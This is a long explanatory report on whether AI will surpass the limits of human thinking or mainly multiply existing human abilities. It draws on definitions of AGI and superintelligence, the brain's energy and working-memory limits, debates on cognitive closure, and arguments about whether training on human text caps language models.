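# Will AI exceed the limits of human thinking, or multiply what people can already do?

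## What the question asks and how today's AI is trained

The most widely used AI systems in 2026 are language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text, mostly written by people. They answer questions, write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some people who study them expect AI to do thinking that no person could do (the surpassing view). Others expect it mainly to supply more of the kind of ability people already have, at greater speed and across more fields (the multiplying view).

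*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* argues for the surpassing view on the grounds that students can exceed their masters. The essay is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A student can learn a teacher's ways of thinking, apply them faster and with fewer mistakes, and combine them into methods the teacher never had. According to the essay, nothing in principle stops a machine from doing the same with human writing. The main text, from early 2025, concedes that models at the time were "not quite there yet". A later note adds that AI has since outperformed human mathematicians in some ways.

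The view that AI will multiply what people can already do starts from the same fact about training. Language models inherit concepts such as force and causality, which people took millennia of observation and experiment to develop. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats it as an open question whether models can go beyond the concepts they inherit, or whether everything superhuman about them comes from speed and memory. If it is only speed and memory, AI amounts to an enormous, fast and well-read workforce, which would still change a great deal.

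Neither view sets a date. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes more specific beliefs that AI will automate AI research within a few years and that this will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Someone can believe that AI will exceed the limits of human thinking and still reject that timetable. Williams leans towards the sceptics on speed and scale, but grants that their best arguments don't refute the predicted direction. Sceptics also disagree with each other, and those who regard AI as a "normal technology" mostly care about how fast its effects spread.

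### Smarter than which humans

"Smarter than humans" can mean several things, some far harder to achieve than others. The lowest bar is a typical person. AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating what share of them it beats. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a "well-educated adult".

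Specialists are a harder comparison. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues that runs from the 50th percentile of skilled adults through the 90th and the 99th to "superhuman", where a system outperforms everyone. Because the percentiles cover only skilled adults, a system at the 50th percentile for translation translates better than half of the people who can translate, and so better than nearly all of the public.

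But people usually do the hardest intellectual work in teams, using computers, laboratories and earlier results. Genewein and colleagues therefore set the bar for superintelligence well above the best individual. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that also finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The date limits the experts' tools, because otherwise they could always win by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem.

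The same difficulty affects the highest bar, all of humanity given time. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, uses the capability of all human civilization as a milestone, according to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 6*. But with unlimited time, humanity's abilities include everything it might ever invent, so comparing AI with humanity is meaningful only within a set time limit.

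The answer can depend entirely on whether AI is compared with individuals or with groups. A system might outperform every individual mathematician but not the whole profession working for a decade. It would do what no person could, so it would satisfy the surpassing view as worded. A defender of the multiplying view can fairly reply that professions already do what no single member could, and that the system has only matched what a group of people can do.

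### Height, breadth, speed and number

The question is confusing partly because "smarter" can refer to four different quantities. Height is how hard a problem a system can solve in one field, compared with the best people in that field. Breadth is how many fields it can handle at a given level. Speed is how fast it works, and number is how many copies run at once.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes full AGI as a tireless worker who combines the abilities of the most capable and effective people in every line of intellectual work, speaks 100 languages, and costs less than the minimum wage. No human being has ever fit that description, so this breadth can seem to exceed the limits of human thinking, even though the worker need not be better than the best person in any one field.

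Working faster is also different from having more workers. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes on an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, compares intelligence to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. The notes then give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

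Nor does number turn into height automatically. *Superminds Test* (2026) gives a condition for when a group is more than its members. Write $f_i(x)$ for what agent $i$ achieves alone on task $x$, and $g$ for what the group achieves under some arrangement for working together. The group shows collective intelligence when

$$g > \max_i f_i(x),$$

that is, when it does better than its best member alone. Agents that never read each other's work are equivalent to so many separate agents, however capable each one is. The gain has to come from the exchange between them.

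Bostrom sorts superintelligence into three forms along similar lines. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that, by the definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, whatever its speed at ordinary ones. Similarly, a chimpanzee could not do algebra even with more time or the help of other chimpanzees.

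Someone who holds the multiplying view can accept speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence, since companies and scientific fields are already groups of minds that achieve more than their members could alone. But the view rules out quality superintelligence. Whether AI reaches "superintelligence" is therefore a poor test of which view is right, unless the form is specified. Genewein and colleagues, for example, think that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would count as superintelligence even if none exceeded human level.

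Bostrom makes a distinction that favours the surpassing view, between what each form of superintelligence can do directly and what it can do by building something else. The three forms differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually create the others, so indirectly they can all do the same things. A very fast population of human-type researchers, for example, might design a system that thinks better than they do. To deny that quality superintelligence could ever exist, a defender of the multiplying view has to claim that these researchers would fail too, which is a much stronger claim than one about the models of 2026.

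### How a language model learns

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Given "The kettle had boiled, so she made the", for example, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, perhaps 0.2 to "tea". If the next word in the document is "tea", the training program computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is about 1.6. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "tea" more probable. If the probability rose to 0.6, the error would fall to about 0.5. The program repeats this across a very large share of what people have written. A model can make some of these predictions by rote, but it will predict the answer to a new sum best if it can add.

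The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may answer "Lima" or produce "What is the capital of Chile?", because quiz sheets contain lists of questions. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, which makes it more like an assistant.

In pretraining, the target is text that somebody wrote. Reinforcement learning adds a different target, which is a high score on a task. The model makes several attempts, each is scored, and training makes whatever earned a higher score more likely. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of names by surname. The model writes sixteen versions, and two pass the tests. Training strengthens the choices that led to those two, and on similar tasks later perhaps five versions in sixteen work. The working programs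 can be ones that no person has ever written. But the model's attempts still reflect habits it acquired from human text, and if all sixteen versions fail, the tests give training nothing to strengthen.

A verifiable reward is a score that an automatic check can compute. For "What is 37 times 48?", the check compares the model's final number with 1,776, however the model reached it. For the sorting program, it runs a set of tests, and for a mathematical proof, it runs proof-checking software. No such check exists for whether a funeral speech is good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as another hard case, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The gains from reinforcement learning have come in coding and mathematics, where a machine can do the checking.

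Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year, the training stages after general pretraining, often built from artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have started to match and exceed pretraining in the amount of computing they use. A few years ago, the description of AI as learning by imitating human text was nearly complete, but it now leaves out a large part of the training.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

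AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, often within the same piece of work. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models that top Epoch's index of overall capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports fast progress on abilities relevant to AI research. But when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

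AI's weak spots have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read Auden's scholarship and annotated 35 works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. He checked the work and found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. The model fixed such problems in minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it had not identified them itself.

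An overall score hides this unevenness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down Epoch's index when GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An average can hide even wider gaps. A system at the 99th percentile in five abilities and the 21st in five others has the same mean as one at the 60th percentile in all ten, but the two would suit different jobs. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile across ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, with speed measured separately. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Real work tends to need several abilities at once, and a very high score in one ability does not make up for the lack of another.

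Measures of task length also need careful interpretation. Williams cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. A task that takes a person forty hours may require a rare insight, or just forty hours of ordinary, careful work. Growth in this measure is therefore strong evidence that AI is becoming more useful, but weaker evidence that it can exceed the limits of human thinking.

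Some critics would drop the comparison with people altogether. An article from the University of Sydney objects that "surpass" assumes humans and AI can be ranked on a single scale, although AI has no body, no needs and no stake in anything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialized abilities, and so a poor reference point for machines. Both are good objections to a single scale, but they are much weaker against comparisons on a particular task. For example, whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who produced it.

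### Training data, height and control

The argument between the two views depends on three points. One is training data. If learning from human writing limits what a model can think, the multiplying view is much stronger, unless reinforcement learning can overcome that limit. Some researchers doubt that text is enough at any scale, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports on several who are trying other approaches.

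Another distinction is between the quality of AI's thinking and its breadth. AI's achievements so far combine better thinking with more attempts, more hours and knowledge of more fields. An achievement supports the view that AI will exceed the limits of human thinking only to the extent that those other advantages don't explain it.

The remaining point is control, or whether people can check and direct what AI does. If AI supplies only human-type thinking, an expert with enough time could follow any step, and the difficulty is the number of steps. If AI thinks in ways that no expert can follow, more time may not help. The multiplying view is not necessarily reassuring, though. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that being much better than people on just one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and speed could be one of them.

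## What limits a human mind

An adult human brain weighs about 1,350 grams and runs on roughly 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *The restless brain* reports that the brain makes up about 2% of body weight but accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use. It also finds that changes in what the brain is doing often add less than 5% to its resting consumption, so a person can't think harder by using much more energy.

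Doubling the number of neurons in a brain would roughly double the energy it uses. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that estimated energy use per neuron varied by only 40%. Newborns have the least energy to spare. By the figures in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, a newborn's 400-gram brain uses about 120 kilocalories a day, or 75% of the baby's intake. A brain with twice the neurons would need about 240, which is more than the 160 or so the baby takes in. Brain size is also limited by the mother's pelvis, which the baby's head has to fit through at birth.

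Machines are less efficient than brains, but they escape these limits because they can be much larger and use far more power. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains, and childbirth doesn't limit its size.

Brains are also slow. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through billions of cycles. The brain compensates by running around 100 billion neurons at once, which works well for vision but helps little with a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, but that human behaviour runs at about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the behavioural rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second.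 English text carries only about one bit per character, because the next letter is usually easy to guess, so someone typing ten characters a second produces about 10 bits per second.

The exact figure is contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages, and 28 to 45 for reading. Even these rates are only tens of bits per second. They measure the speed of thought better than its depth, since a chess move can be specified in a few bits even though choosing it may draw on years of practice.

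Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, is even more limited. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put its capacity at about three or four items. An item can be a chunk, meaning several things a person has learned to treat as one. The letters C, I, A, I, B, M count as six items for someone who has never heard of the CIA or IBM, but two for someone who knows both. They also review earlier experiments in which people who could not rehearse under their breath recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs already learned. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think that memory has a fixed number of slots, and others that it spreads a limited resource more thinly as items are added. Either way,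 people cannot hold a dozen unrelated things in mind precisely. A language model can take in several long books at once and draw on any part of them at each step, although it doesn't use every part equally well.

Finally, each person has only one lifetime to learn and can't copy a skill from somebody else's head. In Patel's 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch mentions an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to go through learning it. Deutsch thinks that transferring a human mind's program to an ape would take intricate changes to its neurons, and there is no easier way to transfer Mandarin between two people. A trained language model, by contrast, is a file of numbers, so copying the file copies everything the model has learned.

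### Are some truths beyond human concepts?

These are all limits of quantity. Some philosophers think there are also limits of kind, so that a human brain could never form certain concepts however long it worked. Colin McGinn gave this idea its standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp electrons, which monkeys presumably can't.

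McGinn illustrates closure with an imaginary mind in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Nobody perceives atoms, so this mind could never form the concept of an atom or explain anything that depends on atoms. It might still notice that there was something to explain, and it would stay puzzled forever. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain accounts for it, but looking inward reveals only the experience, not how it depends on the brain. He suggests we could be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. In *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), he calls knowledge "a matter of biological luck, not divine guarantee".

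He took the idea partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1975 separated problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) explains the distinction through Chomsky's analogy between science and language, in which people may have an inborn capacity for forming scientific theories, as they have one for learning grammar, and each would work for some things and not others. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), Chomsky calls the existence of such limits a truism. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose turns follow the prime numbers, because they lack the concept. What counts as a mystery therefore depends on the species, and Chomsky allows that a differently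 structured intelligence might find our mysteries simple.

Whether greater speed and memory would help depends on which kind of limit this is. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished between not being smart enough for the problem and being "smart in the wrong way", though he suspected that these might be the same. They would call for different machines, however. A faster mind of the human type might succeed if people are merely not smart enough, but it would still fail if they are smart in the wrong way.

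Chomsky's argument makes it likely that human minds have some limits, but it doesn't identify them. McGinn's attempt to identify one is less convincing. He admits that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that cognitive closure is an intuition with no argument to support it, and that it fits intellectual history badly. For example, McGinn himself notes that John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and that it now looks as if Locke was wrong.

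Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that people may be able to state, test and use an answer even if they cannot make it feel natural. Chomsky's own history of physics supports them. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but his equations worked, and later physicists stopped asking for the kind of intelligibility he had wanted. Mathematics let them work with ideas they could not picture. Some people will feel that these physicists gave up real understanding, and a mind that found the same ideas natural might well get further with them.

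### Deutsch's argument that only speed and memory matter

Deutsch denies that there is any kind of thing human minds cannot understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his argument from *The Beginning of Infinity*, which responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch says the brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program that any computer can run. Its hardware is therefore limited only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with paper and computers. If some thought needed special hardware that humans lack, that hardware would still be a kind of computer, so engineers could build a device that computes the same signals and connect it to the brain. Humans could then understand anything that anyone could explain, and Deutsch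 regards the claim that something else is out of reach as an appeal to the supernatural.

If Deutsch is right, no AI could think a thought that people couldn't, in principle, think too. This is the strongest form of the view that AI multiplies what people can already do, and it would hold for any future AI, regardless of its training.

Chomsky replies that an infinite set can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. Similarly, people might keep finding better explanations forever and never reach some of the true ones. The charge of supernaturalism also fails against McGinn, who holds that a property can be out of reach for one type of mind and still have an ordinary place in nature.

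But neither reply deals with the add-on device. If engineers could build one, even a limit of kind would be temporary. Chomsky, however, defines mysteries relative to an organism, and a brain with a new part that supplies new concepts is arguably a new organism. The two positions are closer than they look, because an ordinary human brain may have fixed limits and engineering may still be able to remove them all.

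Deutsch's argument also depends heavily on the phrase "with enough time and memory". A universal computer has unlimited memory in theory, but no real computer does. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that his own computer is only a very good approximation, but that this makes no difference for what he is using it for. For other purposes, limits on time and memory matter a great deal. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one short piece of a word. A person could do the same sums with a pencil, but at one a second, without sleep, it would take more than 6,000 years.

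Deutsch accepts this kind of limit. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. With $n$ cities there are

$$\frac{(n-1)!}{2}$$

possible round trips, which for 30 cities is about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need around ten thousand times the age of the universe. Yet a good algorithm solves a 30-city problem in under a second, because it never looks at most of the routes. A better idea can thus make up for an astronomical shortage of speed, which supports Deutsch's emphasis on explanations over raw computing. Somebody still has to have the idea, though, and people have to do that within one lifetime and with about four chunks in mind at once.

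*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's position to saying that all universal computers are equally capable. This is a little unfair to Deutsch, who explicitly separates what a computer can do in principle from what it has the time and memory to do. But it is a good criticism of anyone who uses universality to predict what people will achieve.

Deutsch also has to explain why people differ so much. Patel told him that over a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch attributes nearly all such differences to culture and interests, and suggests that adults may treat both twins alike because of some unmeasured trait. That is possible, but he doesn't say what the trait is. He could have conceded that healthy brains differ in speed and memory without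 giving up universality.

### Can speed and memory put a thought out of reach?

Writing extends memory, but a person who has written something down hasn't necessarily understood it. One commenter on Deutsch's argument says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, which computers are built on, without any idea why he was doing it. He argues that when a person does a huge calculation with a pencil, any understanding belongs to the person and pencil together, not to the person's brain.

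People usually turn large ideas into chunks. A student who has learned what a derivative is can treat it as a single item and build further ideas on it. A few slots of working memory have been enough for all of mathematics so far because mathematicians keep finding definitions that fit a great deal into one slot. So a thought would be out of human reach if it could not be broken into steps that each involve only a few chunks, or if learning the chunks took longer than a lifetime. Nobody has shown whether any important truths are out of reach in this way. Proofs too long for anyone to read come close, although a reader with enough years could follow each line.

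In practice, limits on speed and memory can put a thought beyond any living person, even if brains and machines can run exactly the same programs. Deutsch would answer that people can speed up their own thinking with whatever technology makes the machine fast. No one has managed this, and it may be harder than adding a faster connection. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that even if an implant carries more signals out of the brain, the person may not form the next decision much sooner. If the machine does the fast thinking and passes on its conclusions, the person gets the result without having had the thought. Even if Deutsch is right about what people could become, the surpassing view only requires AI to outdo people as they are now.

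### Tools, brains and the ranking of species

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Knight Columbia, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this attention to brains is a mistake because biology does not constrain human ability. Modern people differ very little from their distant ancestors in body or brain, but knowledge and tools have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

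They therefore reject a popular picture that ranks species by intelligence, with AI far above humans. They say intelligence is poorly defined across species and can't be measured on a single scale. In their view, power matters instead, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and humans gain power by using tools, which now include AI. They concede that people are slow, which is why machines beat them so thoroughly at chess, but they expect speed to matter that much in few real-world tasks.

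The history is right, and it also counts against McGinn. A hunter-gatherer of 30,000 years ago would have found quantum theory baffling, despite having a brain much like those that later produced it. A problem can baffle people simply because the tools for understanding it don't exist yet.

Comparing ancient and modern humans shows how much tools can add to a human brain. It can't show that brains don't matter, because both have essentially the same brain. Learning what the brain itself contributes requires comparing different brains, such as those of humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee with access to a library still can't learn physics. People accumulated tools because their brains allowed them to invent tools and teach others to use them.

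The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, makes a related reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too. It isn't obvious whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, the group says, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. This counts against the claim that comparisons between species are meaningless, but it doesn't show that AI will ever surpass Mozart by as much as he surpassed the shrew.

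They also deny that "the human level" exists. The most talented person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most talented person in a city of a million, and people keep breaking records. They think it would be strange if the best performance so far were the best possible.

Their evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival on the African savanna, where forecasting elections or proving theorems had no benefit. The energy figures make this argument more persuasive. If every extra neuron needs about the same amount of food, selection would have stopped enlarging the brain once the gains in survival and reproduction no longer outweighed the extra food required. That stopping point is unrelated to how useful more thinking could be in physics or mathematics. The enormous range of mathematical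 talent among people with similar-sized brains also suggests that evolution never selected strongly for that ability.

None of this establishes how much room there is above human ability. The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that for some skills, forecasting in particular, people could already be at the limit. A reader's comment under the essay adds that athletic records tend to improve by smaller and smaller amounts, and that a better argument would show that AI depends on something with a much higher limit than muscle or brain tissue. Electrical power and the number of processors in a building are good candidates, since both can grow far beyond what fits in a skull. But extra hardware only helps if a machine has learned something worth doing with it, and today's language models begin by learning from what people have written.

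## Whether learning from human text caps a model at human level

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes, and goes on to reject, an argument that pretraining limits a model to human ability. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. People can't write down what nobody knows or use skills that nobody has, so it seems that a model could predict all their text without exceeding them in anything, and any further ability would earn no reward. The essay illustrates the argument with the genome of the next pandemic virus. Nobody knows that genome, so it isn't in the training text, and a model doesn't need it to predict that text. The same seems to apply to proofs that are too hard for any mathematician.

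Training can penalise a model for being right. Suppose that 70% of the documents that name Australia's capital say Sydney and 30% correctly say Canberra. A model that matches these proportions has an average error of about 0.61, using the negative logarithm as before. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average error of about 3.23, so training pushes it towards answering Sydney.

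### Language models as imitators

Some early experiments seemed to support the cap argument. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that a language model is like writing, print and libraries, which pass on what other people have found out, and that it is a mistake to think of it as an individual with some level of intelligence. They say culture advances through imitation, which spreads existing skills, and innovation, which produces new ones through contact with the world. Language models are very good at imitation, but the psychologists expected them to do badly at innovation.

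*Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study that tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Some questions were about which everyday objects go together. Others were about which object could do a job when the usual tool was missing. In one example, the job was to draw a circle without a compass, and the choices were a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot is the right answer because you can trace around it.

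| | Which objects go together | Which object could do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Best model on each task | 83% | 75% |
| Worst model on each task | 59% | 8% |

In a related experiment, children played with a machine that lights up when certain blocks or combinations of blocks are placed on it. Even four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. When the researchers described the children's observations to several language models, the models struggled to infer the rule. Yiu told the Association that AI can transmit what people already know but "is not an innovator".

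These results cover models from 2023, and even then they were weak evidence for a ceiling. All five models had learned from human text, but their scores on the missing-tool questions ranged from 8% to 75%, and the best model scored only ten points below the children. If learning from text were the obstacle, the models' scores would probably have been closer together.

Yiu and colleagues also say that a model's success at a task suggests the ability can develop through imitation alone. By that standard, any task that models later mastered would not have needed innovation. But newer models have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their successes no longer show what a model can learn from text alone.

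### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The cap argument assumes that predicting a text takes no more ability than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky replies that it can take much more. Suppose somebody picks two prime numbers, multiplies them, and writes "8051 = 83 × 97". A reader who has seen only "8051 =" has to factor the number to predict "83", which is harder than multiplying the primes.

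Training rewards a model for learning to factor numbers, even if the writer of the text never needed to. Suppose a model has learned that certain lines give a number followed by its two prime factors, with the smaller one first. For 8051, the smaller prime must be below the square root, which is about 89.7, so there are 24 candidates. Simple checks on the digits rule out 2, 3 and 5. Guessing evenly among the other 21 gives an error of about 3.0, while a model that can factor 8051 has an error close to zero.

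Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT (OpenAI's series of language models) to factor very large numbers this way. He uses the example to show that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. This is also true of more ordinary text. Scientists run experiments because they can't predict the results, but a model has to predict the results section of their paper. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph, but the model has only a fixed amount of computation for each word.

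Predicting which mistake a particular person will make is another example, because it helps to know both the right answer and how that person thinks. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing an error-prone character. Correctly guessing the character's errors doesn't mean she would make them herself.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* adds that human minds didn't produce everything people have put online. The internet contains games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, and a model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict those games better. Similarly, when a new pandemic virus appears, laboratories will publish its genome, and a model that understood viral evolution extremely well would predict that sequence better.

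The argument that learning from human text caps a model at human level fails as stated, because a model can predict a lot of ordinary text better by being more capable than the people who wrote it.

### How much of the task models learn

It doesn't follow that models will learn to do these things. A critical comment under Yudkowsky's essay points out that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that you can infer very little about those people from the difficulty of the task. Models also learn in small steps, so they usually learn a skill only if it is of some use while half-learned.

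Another exchange under the essay shows why this matters, using the example of a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. If the code comes before the text, a model could in theory predict it by guessing the text first and computing the code from it. But its chance of getting the whole code right would be tiny. Assigning each character a probability based on its usual frequency works better from the start, so training favours that and the model never learns the harder method.

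Models are still getting better at prediction, however. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. The record uses log-perplexity, the average of the same negative logarithm over many words or pieces of words. OpenAI calculated it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

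According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. There is no sign yet of a ceiling on how well models can predict.

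Better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better thinking, though. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity doesn't measure success at tasks, although he is fascinated by how well it tracks the capability models seem to have in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this himself. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Even if we could forecast the score perfectly, we wouldn't know when a model will surpass people at a particular kind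 of thinking.

### A good predictor still writes like a person

Even if a model has learned more than the writers of its training text knew, its output may not show it. A perfect predictor that continues a chess game between two beginners will make the blunders a beginner would make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who is cleverer than the character she plays, which is all the audience sees.

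One way around this is to ask for a different character. A comment under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* speculates that a model might produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis if the prompt announced a proof "that has been verified extensively". That would have been unlikely to work with a model trained only to predict human text. Until November 2026, every document that announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either contained a wrong proof or was fiction, so the most accurate prediction would have been another wrong proof.

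The same critical comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepts that predicting human text doesn't cap a model at human level, but it rejects Yudkowsky's further conclusion that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as people do. Yudkowsky bases that conclusion on what he calls a "naked mathematical truth", that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. The critic replies that human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report. To do that perfectly, a brain would have to understand everything in the observable universe that can be understood. For example, the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson needed a model of what billions of particle collisions would register on their detectors. In the critic's view, the perfect versions of both tasks are about equally hard, and neither brains nor language models come close to either.

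The critic says that how a model thinks depends on its structure and the computing power available to it. If a person repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, copying the reasoning behind it may be the least computationally demanding way to predict the next one. Random slips aren't worth the computation needed to predict them. So a model with limited resources could end up thinking quite like a person, at least in some respects.

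Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant that being a human is not enough to do a GPT's task. This is true but doesn't tell us much, since, as the critic says, GPT-4 would also fail at what people do. In 2023, GPT-4 was already better than any person at predicting text, yet Yudkowsky himself wrote that it was still less smart than a human in many ways. The critic attributes GPT-4's advantage to "width", because it modelled the writing of all humanity, which no single mind could do. In this report's terms, that is breadth, and it came well before any comparable gain in height.

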